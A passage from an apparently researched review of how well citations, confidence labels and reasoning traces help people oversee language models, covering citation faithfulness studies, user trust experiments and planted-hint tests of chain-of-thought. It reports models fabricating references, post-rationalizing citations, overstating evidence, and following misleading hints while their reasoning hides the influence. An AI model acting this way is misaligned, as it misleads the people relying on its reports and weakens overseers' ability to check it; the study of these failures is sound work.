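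Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference between support and use with a model that generates the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One document the model was given contains the same claim, and another describes Berlin as having the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation passes all three tests. If the model answers from memory and then cites the first document because it matches the answer, which is called post-rationalization, the citation passes on existence and support but fails on use. A model that answers from memory might also cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", and this citation fails on support too.

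Software can check whether a cited page exists by requesting it, and a person can check whether the page supports the claim by reading it. Neither can tell from the answer whether the model used the page, because the citation looks the same either way.

Researchers usually summarise support with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose a draft radiology report contains four statements that need a citation:

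| Statement | Sources cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on blood thinners need a second scan | A, B | A, B |
| The second scan does not need contrast dye | C | C |
| Children need a lower dose | D | None (D covers only adults) |
| Most bleeds of this size stop within a day | None | None |

Two of the four statements have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations provide support, so precision is 75%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6.

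A system can raise its precision by citing only the easiest statements, and its recall by attaching many sources to each statement. Precision can also be high when the citations are useless. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the fact the user asked for.

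### Sources that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten systems that can search the web. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses returned an error or no connection. The researchers classed these addresses as stale if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had a saved copy, and as hallucinated if it did not. By this definition, 3% to 13% of all the addresses were hallucinated.

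| System | Did not resolve | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Together they hallucinated 10.7% of addresses, against 4.8% for the other eight. The difference is due to Gemini's agent, since OpenAI's had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, but some of the rates could be too high because a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated.

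In a second test, with questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited for medicine did not resolve, compared with 4.0% for mathematics.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking web addresses while they wrote. The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. An audit with a real browser found that about 11% of these unclassified addresses were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the failure rates. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept producing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still failed.

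Newer models with search rarely cite dead links. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), only one of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed. But models still invent references when they write them from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models released in 2026, working without web search, fabricated the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time, which is the right response when a model cannot check a reference.

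Even peer reviewers can miss fabricated references. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 found fabricated citations in 53 of them. Another conference, ICLR, used an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms. An overseer can therefore use a checker to choose which references to look up, but should not reject a reference just because it was flagged.

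### Real sources that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with citations. Software paired each citation with the text it seemed to belong to, then checked whether the link worked and fetched the page. A language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the text. The researchers calibrated its fact checks by reviewing 50 to 100 of them.

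| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links from these models nearly always led to a real page, usually on the right subject. An overseer who checked only the page's existence and subject would miss most of the faulty citations. Newer models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

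The test was strict, so a failed citation does not always mean the statement was false. A citation failed if the page contradicted the text, if the page did not mention a fact in it, or if the judge was uncertain. The software also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which the model may not have meant it to cover. It checked each page separately, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both.

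Cited pages supported the models' claims less often when the models did more searching. When GPT-5.4 could make at most two tool calls, such as searches, 78.6% of its citations were to pages that supported the facts stated. This fell to 45.9% at ten calls and 16.7% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80.0% at two calls to 57.9% at 150. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. Some of the decline could also come from the strict test, if longer research led the models to write more sentences that combined several pages.

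To find out where such errors begin, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems. Each one divides the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator directs the work and produces the final report. The method compares each agent's output with what that agent received, and sorts errors into four types:

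- **Hallucination:** the agent's input does not fully support the statement.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the statement depends on input that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the citations it needed and dropped others.

Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, which used GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and a small open model for its researcher agents. It was 28.5% for MS-Agent, which used GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which used the small open model gpt-oss-20b throughout. The sample had only 20 questions, and the automated judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

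In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems. Many of the failed statements were therefore based on something the orchestrator had read, but a reader could not find it from the citations. TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem, because 95% of its errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that did not contain it.

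In one case from AI-Q, a search tool summarised several articles about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases, a claim that appeared in none of them. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached the articles' URLs, and the orchestrator copied both into the report. Both agents accurately passed on what they received, so the overseer would see a false claim with several respectable sources.

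Steps that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of cases, while most steps that combined documents did much worse. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original text snippets instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations had a similar effect on recall. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the size of the gain in recall is uncertain.

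Checking sentences individually can miss a conclusion that is too strong for the evidence as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In one of their examples, a report concluded that a certain way of generating images looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion. One paper it cited supported this with a human evaluation in which the paper's model beat a version of Stable Diffusion, but the model scored lower on a benchmark in the same paper.

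To measure smoothing, one AI agent searches all of a report's cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. They tested newer models than the other studies of support:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, across four datasets |
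|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Scores of 5, which include conclusions with no support, were rare for every commercial system. The typical fault was therefore overstatement, which is hard to notice because a reader who opens a source will find something that agrees with the report. The rates depend on a model's judgment of how much qualification a conclusion needs, and an agent told to look for objections will often find some. But the test was the same for every system, so the large differences between them are still informative.

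Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing, but reading them cannot explain all the differences between systems, because Luna was among the best.

### Whether the model used the source

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of citations a critical but unverified assumption. Wallat and colleagues tested it by adding a few words of a model's answer to an unrelated document. If the model cites a document because it took the answer from there, this addition should not lead it to cite the unrelated one.

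They used Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents, and questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model answered each question from five documents and cited them. The researchers took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it:

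- 57% of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited
- 55% of the time if the original answer had cited it for something else
- 12% of the time if it was a random document

Wallat and colleagues found that a planted phrase attracted a citation 57% of the time. They conclude that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, but they did not measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite the altered document without dropping the original one.

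Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with tighter controls on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its citation to the original.

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. They then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from the answer and added them to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

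The citation moved to a previously uncited passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three datasets that draw on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of claims in a fourth that draws on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell why the last rate was so much lower, so these rates should not be treated as fixed properties of the model.

These figures depend on a control that the original test lacked. The model might cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan calculate

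attributable rate = P(cites the passage, with the words planted) − P(cites the passage, without them)

For a passage the model ignored, the second term is zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to always give the same output for the same input.

The control matters much more when the altered passage is one that the answer already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the answer cited, so without the planted words, the rate of citing the passage anywhere in the answer is 100%. With the planted words, the rate is 79% to 90%, so planting them made a citation of the passage less likely. Without the control, those rates would suggest that post-rationalization is very common. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that the words came from, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%.

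A model told to answer from the passages might simply be following its instructions when it moves a citation, because the changed passage does contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied. The explanation is weak in the Joker case, where the added words do not form a complete sentence. It would be stronger if the added words made the passage support the claim.

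The test also misses some unfaithful citations. A model that learned in training who played the Joker might ignore the planted words and cite the article about Ledger, even though it didn't need the article to answer. Context ablation is a more direct check. It removes the cited passage to see whether the answer changes.

Models can also fail to cite sources they seem to have used. Amani and colleagues report that a non-trivial share of claims in chatbot answers could be traced to pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. An overseer who opened only the cited pages would not see where those claims probably came from.

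### Does use matter if the source supports the claim?

As with other explanations, an overseer who can check a statement directly may not need to know how the model reached it. On this view, researchers should worry about whether citations support the claims they are attached to, because failure rates are higher there, and treat citations as suggestions for further reading.

This is a good argument when the source is short, clear and easy to open. Wallat and colleagues point out that legal and medical documents are often too complex to check quickly, and then it matters whether the model actually used the source it cited.

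A model that decides on an answer first may also look only for passages that agree with it. Suppose one guideline recommends a second scan within six hours and a newer one recommends four. A model that answers "six hours" from memory could cite the older guideline. The citation would support the claim, but the radiologist would not learn that the guidelines differ.

Whether a model used the documents it cites matters even more to someone deciding whether to rely on a system for months. A hospital that updates its guidelines needs the system's answers to change with them. According to Wallat and colleagues, if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a model that relied on it should change its statement or turn to other evidence. A hospital could test this without access to the model's internals by changing "six hours" to "four hours" in a test copy of a guideline and asking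 again. If the answer still said six hours and cited the altered guideline, staff would know that the citations were unreliable.

### Training models to cite better

Developers often train search agents by rewarding them when their final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None was significantly less likely than the original model to follow the planted words, and one, R-Search, was significantly more likely to do so on the web dataset (5.9% against 2.9%). This is unsurprising, since the reward depends on the answer and not on which passage the agent cites. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents fixed passages, so it does not show how they cite after searching for themselves.

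Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward the citations themselves. Their method uses context ablation to ask whether the cited sentences were necessary and sufficient for a statement. If r is the statement, C the full context and E the cited sentences, then:

- necessity: ln p(r, given C) − ln p(r, given C without E)
- sufficiency: ln p(r, given only E) − ln p(r, given C)

The reward is the sum of the two, in which the terms for the full context cancel:

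reward = ln p(r, given only E) − ln p(r, given C without E)

Suppose the model would write the statement with probability 0.6 given only the cited sentences, and 0.2 given only the rest of the text. The reward is ln(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1. Citing irrelevant sentences would get a negative reward, because the model would be more likely to write the statement from the rest of the text than from those sentences. The score comes from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label citations as good or bad.

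Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already trained to cite sentences. For each statement, they generated ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the average F1 score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 77.5. They then used 2,000 examples to train the model to prefer the better citations, so that it no longer had to generate ten each time. After this training, the model scored 77.9, or 79.1 when it also chose from ten candidates. The training hardly affected the accuracy of its answers.

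Training directly on the winning citations also taught the model to cite more text, because those citations tended to be slightly longer. On one dataset its precision was only 62.9%. Chuang and colleagues then added random nearby sentences to the losing citations until the lengths matched, and precision on that dataset rose to 82.3%.

SelfCite rewards a model for citing passages it used, but the benchmark measures whether the citations support the claims, with GPT-4o as the judge. The results therefore show that rewarding use can improve support, at least for a small model, but not how often the trained model would still cite a passage with planted words. Like context attribution, the reward works poorly for facts the model already knows, because good and bad citations for those facts get similar scores.

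Khan and Bhuyan propose using their own test in training. Developers would plant a few words of the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again and penalise it if the citation moves. This would directly discourage matching on surface wording, and it needs no judge. They have not tried it, and a model could learn to avoid planted words without learning to cite the passage it used.

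## What readers do with citations and confidence labels

A citation that does not support its claim does little harm if the reader opens the source and notices. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways readers might respond to citations. They might follow the links and check the answer, which would reduce overreliance, or they might take the links as a sign of credibility and not check, which would increase it.

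If readers check citations, they should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they would without citations. If they treat citations as signs of credibility instead, they should accept more of both, and irrelevant citations should be about as convincing as relevant ones.

### Random and broken citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) compared real citations with random ones. Each of their 303 participants typed in ten questions, and ChatGPT answered each in up to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and hovering over a number showed a web address. Some participants got addresses from a web search based on the answer. Others got addresses the software picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

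Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The estimated rise from random citations was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.1.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their data support this only weakly. Judging by the group sizes, a rise of 0.1 is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. They also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

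The gap in ratings between answers with relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Participants could tell the citations apart only by hovering over them, which they did for about one answer in ten. Checking would have had to lower the ratings of those answers by nearly three points to explain the whole gap, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

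Stronger evidence comes from a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults by Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*. Participants read summaries from Google's AI Overviews, which appear above ordinary search results, on nine topics such as vaccines and gun control. Some participants saw summaries with reference links, which were either valid or else broken or invented. The links made people trust the summaries more and made them more willing to share them, whether or not the links were valid. The effect was larger for people without a college degree. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics when the topics were analysed separately.

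People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links encouraged some of them to look further. But average trust still did not depend on whether the links were valid.

### Does checking a citation lower trust?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked citations reported lower trust. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them.

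This does not show that checking caused the lower trust, because the doubt may have come first. The researchers expected readers who already distrusted an answer to check it more, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means not monitoring them. A strange or vague answer could also lead readers to check it more and trust it less, regardless of what the citation shows.

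Finding a random citation did not seem to shake people's trust in the chatbot, since the researchers found no drop in their ratings of its next answers. The researchers did not choose at random which readers opened a source, so they could not measure the effect of checking. They also counted hovering over a citation number as checking, although this showed only an address and not whether the page supported the answer.

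### Right answers and wrong answers

Trust ratings do not show whether citations help people catch errors. To test this, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Its answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), three clickable sources, both or neither.

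The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta and how often they were correct when Theta was wrong. Because there were only two options, the second figure is the error recovery rate. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are calculated here from these averages.

| Shown with the answer | Theta right: people agreed and were correct | Theta wrong: people agreed | Theta wrong: people were correct | d′ | c |
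|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 31.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so they mainly raised the criterion. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they improved sensitivity and hardly changed the criterion. This is consistent with the hope that sources help people check answers. But even with sources, d′ was only 0.15, so people could barely tell Theta's wrong answers from its right ones. Sensitivity was negative without sources because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

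Some participants did treat sources as a sign of credibility. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had none. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as in the table but Theta were right 90% of the time, they would be correct on 74% of questions with both explanations and sources, and on 69% with sources alone. With both, they would also accept about one more wrong answer in every 100 questions, so a hospital that cares most about missed errors might still prefer sources alone.

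Explanations for wrong answers were more useful when they contradicted themselves. People were correct 30.3% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 16.7% when it did not. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Only three questions had such contradictions, and no explanation for a right answer did, so the experiment did not measure how many false alarms contradictions would cause.

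Citations also seemed to help people spot errors by a chatbot that analyses records of events, according to the 2026 paper *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. The paper's two experiments, with 90 people each, compared citations linking to the analysis behind a claim, computer code, and no explanation. When the chatbot made occasional errors, people appeared to rate its incorrect claims as less accurate if the claims had citations.

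Theta's sources were all real and relevant, and usually accurate. Many citations in commercial products do not support the claims they are attached to, so users of those products may benefit less.

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One of them took a citation to mean that the information came from that source. This inference is unsafe even if the source supports the claim, because the model may have generated the claim first and then found a source to match it (post-rationalization).

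### How often people open sources

The people who thought aloud clicked on sources 64% of the time. In the main experiment, which was online, people clicked on them only 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. Being watched may have made the first group more careful.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found similarly low rates with nine commercial chatbots. The researchers asked participants to judge the accuracy of each chatbot's answers but did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate. But the study had only 12 participants, all undergraduates, and used chatbots from July 2025, so it is weak evidence about differences between chatbots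 or about professionals who are responsible for the result.

People clicked on cited sources even less in ordinary web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those results pages. Pew counted only the first three cited links. However, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same percentages, says that desktop users saw no more than three unless they asked for more.

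People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused this whole difference, because they appeared more often for questions and long searches. Many searches, such as those about trivial matters, need no checking, so a click rate of 1% does not mean that people would check only 1% of important claims.

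Researchers have more reason to look at sources. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. One of Asta's tools writes reports about scientific literature, in which clicking on a citation opens a card with supporting excerpts and a link to the paper's page. The rate of clicking on citations rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries, which suggests that people learn to use them.

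Few users clicked through to the paper's page, perhaps because the excerpts were enough. They did so for 5.5% of the reports that a language model judged high quality and 3.8% of those it judged low quality. Clicks may reflect interest in a topic as much as an effort to catch errors, since the weaker reports should have attracted more clicks if people had clicked mainly out of doubt.

Click rates also miss people who check an answer elsewhere. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month for *When Should I Trust This?* in May 2025. About 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online, followed by reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom. These are self-reports, and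 some people may have overstated how much they check.

### What "85% confident" means to readers

Some interfaces also show how confident the system is in an answer. Readers could use this to decide which answers to check, but only if they know what the number means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs that included an answer about a medicine's side effects labelled with 85% confidence. The participants interpreted such labels in different ways, and several switched between interpretations during the interview.

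Suppose the label appears on a report with 20 statements:

| What the reader thinks "85% confident" means | What the reader would expect |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being correct | About a one-in-seven chance that the answer is wrong |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | About three wrong statements |
| 85% of the answer matches its source | About three statements that differ from the source, which may itself be wrong |
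| The system has already verified the answer | Little or nothing left to check |

One interviewee said that a high confidence label would mean the system had double-checked its answer, so they would not need to. A reader who thinks this would skip the check that the label was supposed to prompt. A reader who takes an 85% label to mean that 85% of the answer is accurate would instead look for mistakes, even in an answer that had none.

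Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. One said they would want 100% for a question about their health. Many also wanted to see the sources behind a confidence score, though they admitted they might not take the time to read them.

Warren and colleagues then tested labels and sources in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The screenshot showed a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or none of these.

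People rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The type of indicator accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. No two types differed significantly in perceived accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, received the lowest trust ratings, though the differences were small.

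The level of confidence also had a small effect. Answers labeled high confidence scored 3.77 and those labeled low confidence scored 3.62, a gap about as large as the one between right and wrong answers. High-confidence labels raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so the experiment does not show whether well-calibrated labels would help people catch errors.

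After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Overseers often get no such feedback, or get it too late, so they may have to act on their first impression alone.

The experiment's design may partly explain the small effects. Participants had no decision to make, and they saw only screenshots, so they could not open the sources. The experiment therefore tests how people react to seeing a source icon, not whether reading the source helps.

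### Readers who open the source and readers who do not

The experiment with Theta lets us compare people who opened sources with people who did not. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

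People who opened a source did better, especially when Theta was wrong. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more often. But 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because a source contradicted it, which is direct evidence that checking helped some of them. Even so, people who opened a source gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when Theta was wrong. Perhaps they did not find the relevant passage or trusted Theta's account of it.

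People also spent longer on a question when they opened a source, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes when they did not. At about a minute per citation, an overseer would need half an hour to check a report with 30 citations, and longer if the sources were clinical guidelines.

Explanations may make people less likely to check sources. People opened sources for 28% of answers without an explanation and 25% of answers with one, although this difference could be due to chance.

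People who did not open the sources were no worse at rejecting Theta's wrong answers than people who saw no sources. The links in Li and Aral's experiment raised trust whether or not they were valid, but higher trust ratings do not always mean people accept more errors. Citations may do little harm to most readers who do not click, but they also offer little protection. For example, a radiologist who does not open a cited guideline sees the same link whether the guideline recommends a second scan or never mentions one.

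## Reasoning shown to users

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and many products show users some version of these steps. Users can read the steps on the screen, whereas they have to open a source to check a citation. For example, a radiologist who asks a model whether a patient needs a second scan could notice from the steps that the model has the patient's age wrong. The steps may also reveal why the model gave its answer, depending partly on which text the product shows.

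### Trace, summary and justification

A raw reasoning trace is the unedited text a model writes before answering. The model generates each word from all the words before it, so the trace can influence the answer. But the answer can also depend on things that don't appear in the trace, such as a leading remark in the user's question.

Users of the leading commercial models rarely see the raw reasoning trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary. A summary can leave out signs of doubt. In one of the study's examples, the raw trace applied a rule for simplifying an integral, expressed doubt about whether the rule always holds, and derived it again. The summary, written by a second model, stated the rule, which was correct, but did not mention the doubt.

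A justification is an explanation that a model writes after the answer is fixed, for example when a user asks "why?". Like a citation added afterwards, it cannot show how the model arrived at the answer. Palod and colleagues produced justifications for their experiment by giving a model a question and an answer and telling it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

All of these texts can read like step-by-step reasoning, so a user may not know which one is on the screen.

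### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Researchers usually do not know the true reasons for a model's answer, so they test faithfulness by adding a reason themselves:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
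4. Check whether the trace mentions that the hint influenced the answer.

The result is

acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint's influence / all answers switched to the hint

Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly, then switches to a hinted wrong answer on 80 of them. If 32 of those 80 traces mention the hint's influence, the rate is 40%. The other 120 questions do not count, because the hint did not change the answer.

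*CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that suggest wrong answers, on questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so that a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be the model's own mistake. It also uses open-ended questions, because with four options, a model that switched from the right answer at random would pick the hinted one a third of the time. Its trace would then look unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

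Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Such patterns changed the models' answers to new questions, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six types of hint to test whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints that influence their answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not a sign of faithfulness. When models were trained in settings that rewarded using a hint, they learned to use the hints but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

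### Newer results

Acknowledgment rates vary widely among more recent models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six types of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than model size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to an expert's opinion and 35.5% for hints about an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

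The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the 50-point gap between the best and worst models is too large for the scoring method to explain.

In medicine, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that misleading hints made Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini switch to the hinted wrong answer on 72% to 82% of questions. When given a misleading hint, Claude mentioned it about half the time, and the other two almost never did. A doctor can easily give such a hint by accident. If a radiologist asks, "I think this is an old bleed, do you agree?", the model may agree just because of how the question was asked, while its reasoning reads like an independent second opinion. The radiologist can check for this by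 asking again in a new conversation without giving a view.

Some researchers object that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any trace is shorter than a full account of the computation and has to leave things out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by generating several traces for each question and checking whether any mentioned the hint. With more traces, the share of questions with at least one mention rose sharply for hints from a professor, but hardly at all for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. The paper takes the rise as evidence that the professor's view influenced the model throughout and that individual traces were incomplete, not false. However, only 36% of the traces that its automated judge marked as mentioning the hint really did.

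This distinction matters less to an overseer than to someone studying how models work, because an overseer normally sees one trace and would be misled by the omission either way. A more serious limit for overseers is that hint tests cover only the influences researchers thought to plant. A model that always mentions a professor's opinion could still leave out something else that affected its answer. Evidence from a model's internal activity can sometimes fill this gap by contradicting the method the model describes.

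### What the answer leaves out

Hint tests usually examine the raw trace, which most users do not see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the trace with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where one of 12 models had followed a misleading hint. Software searched each text for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
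|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

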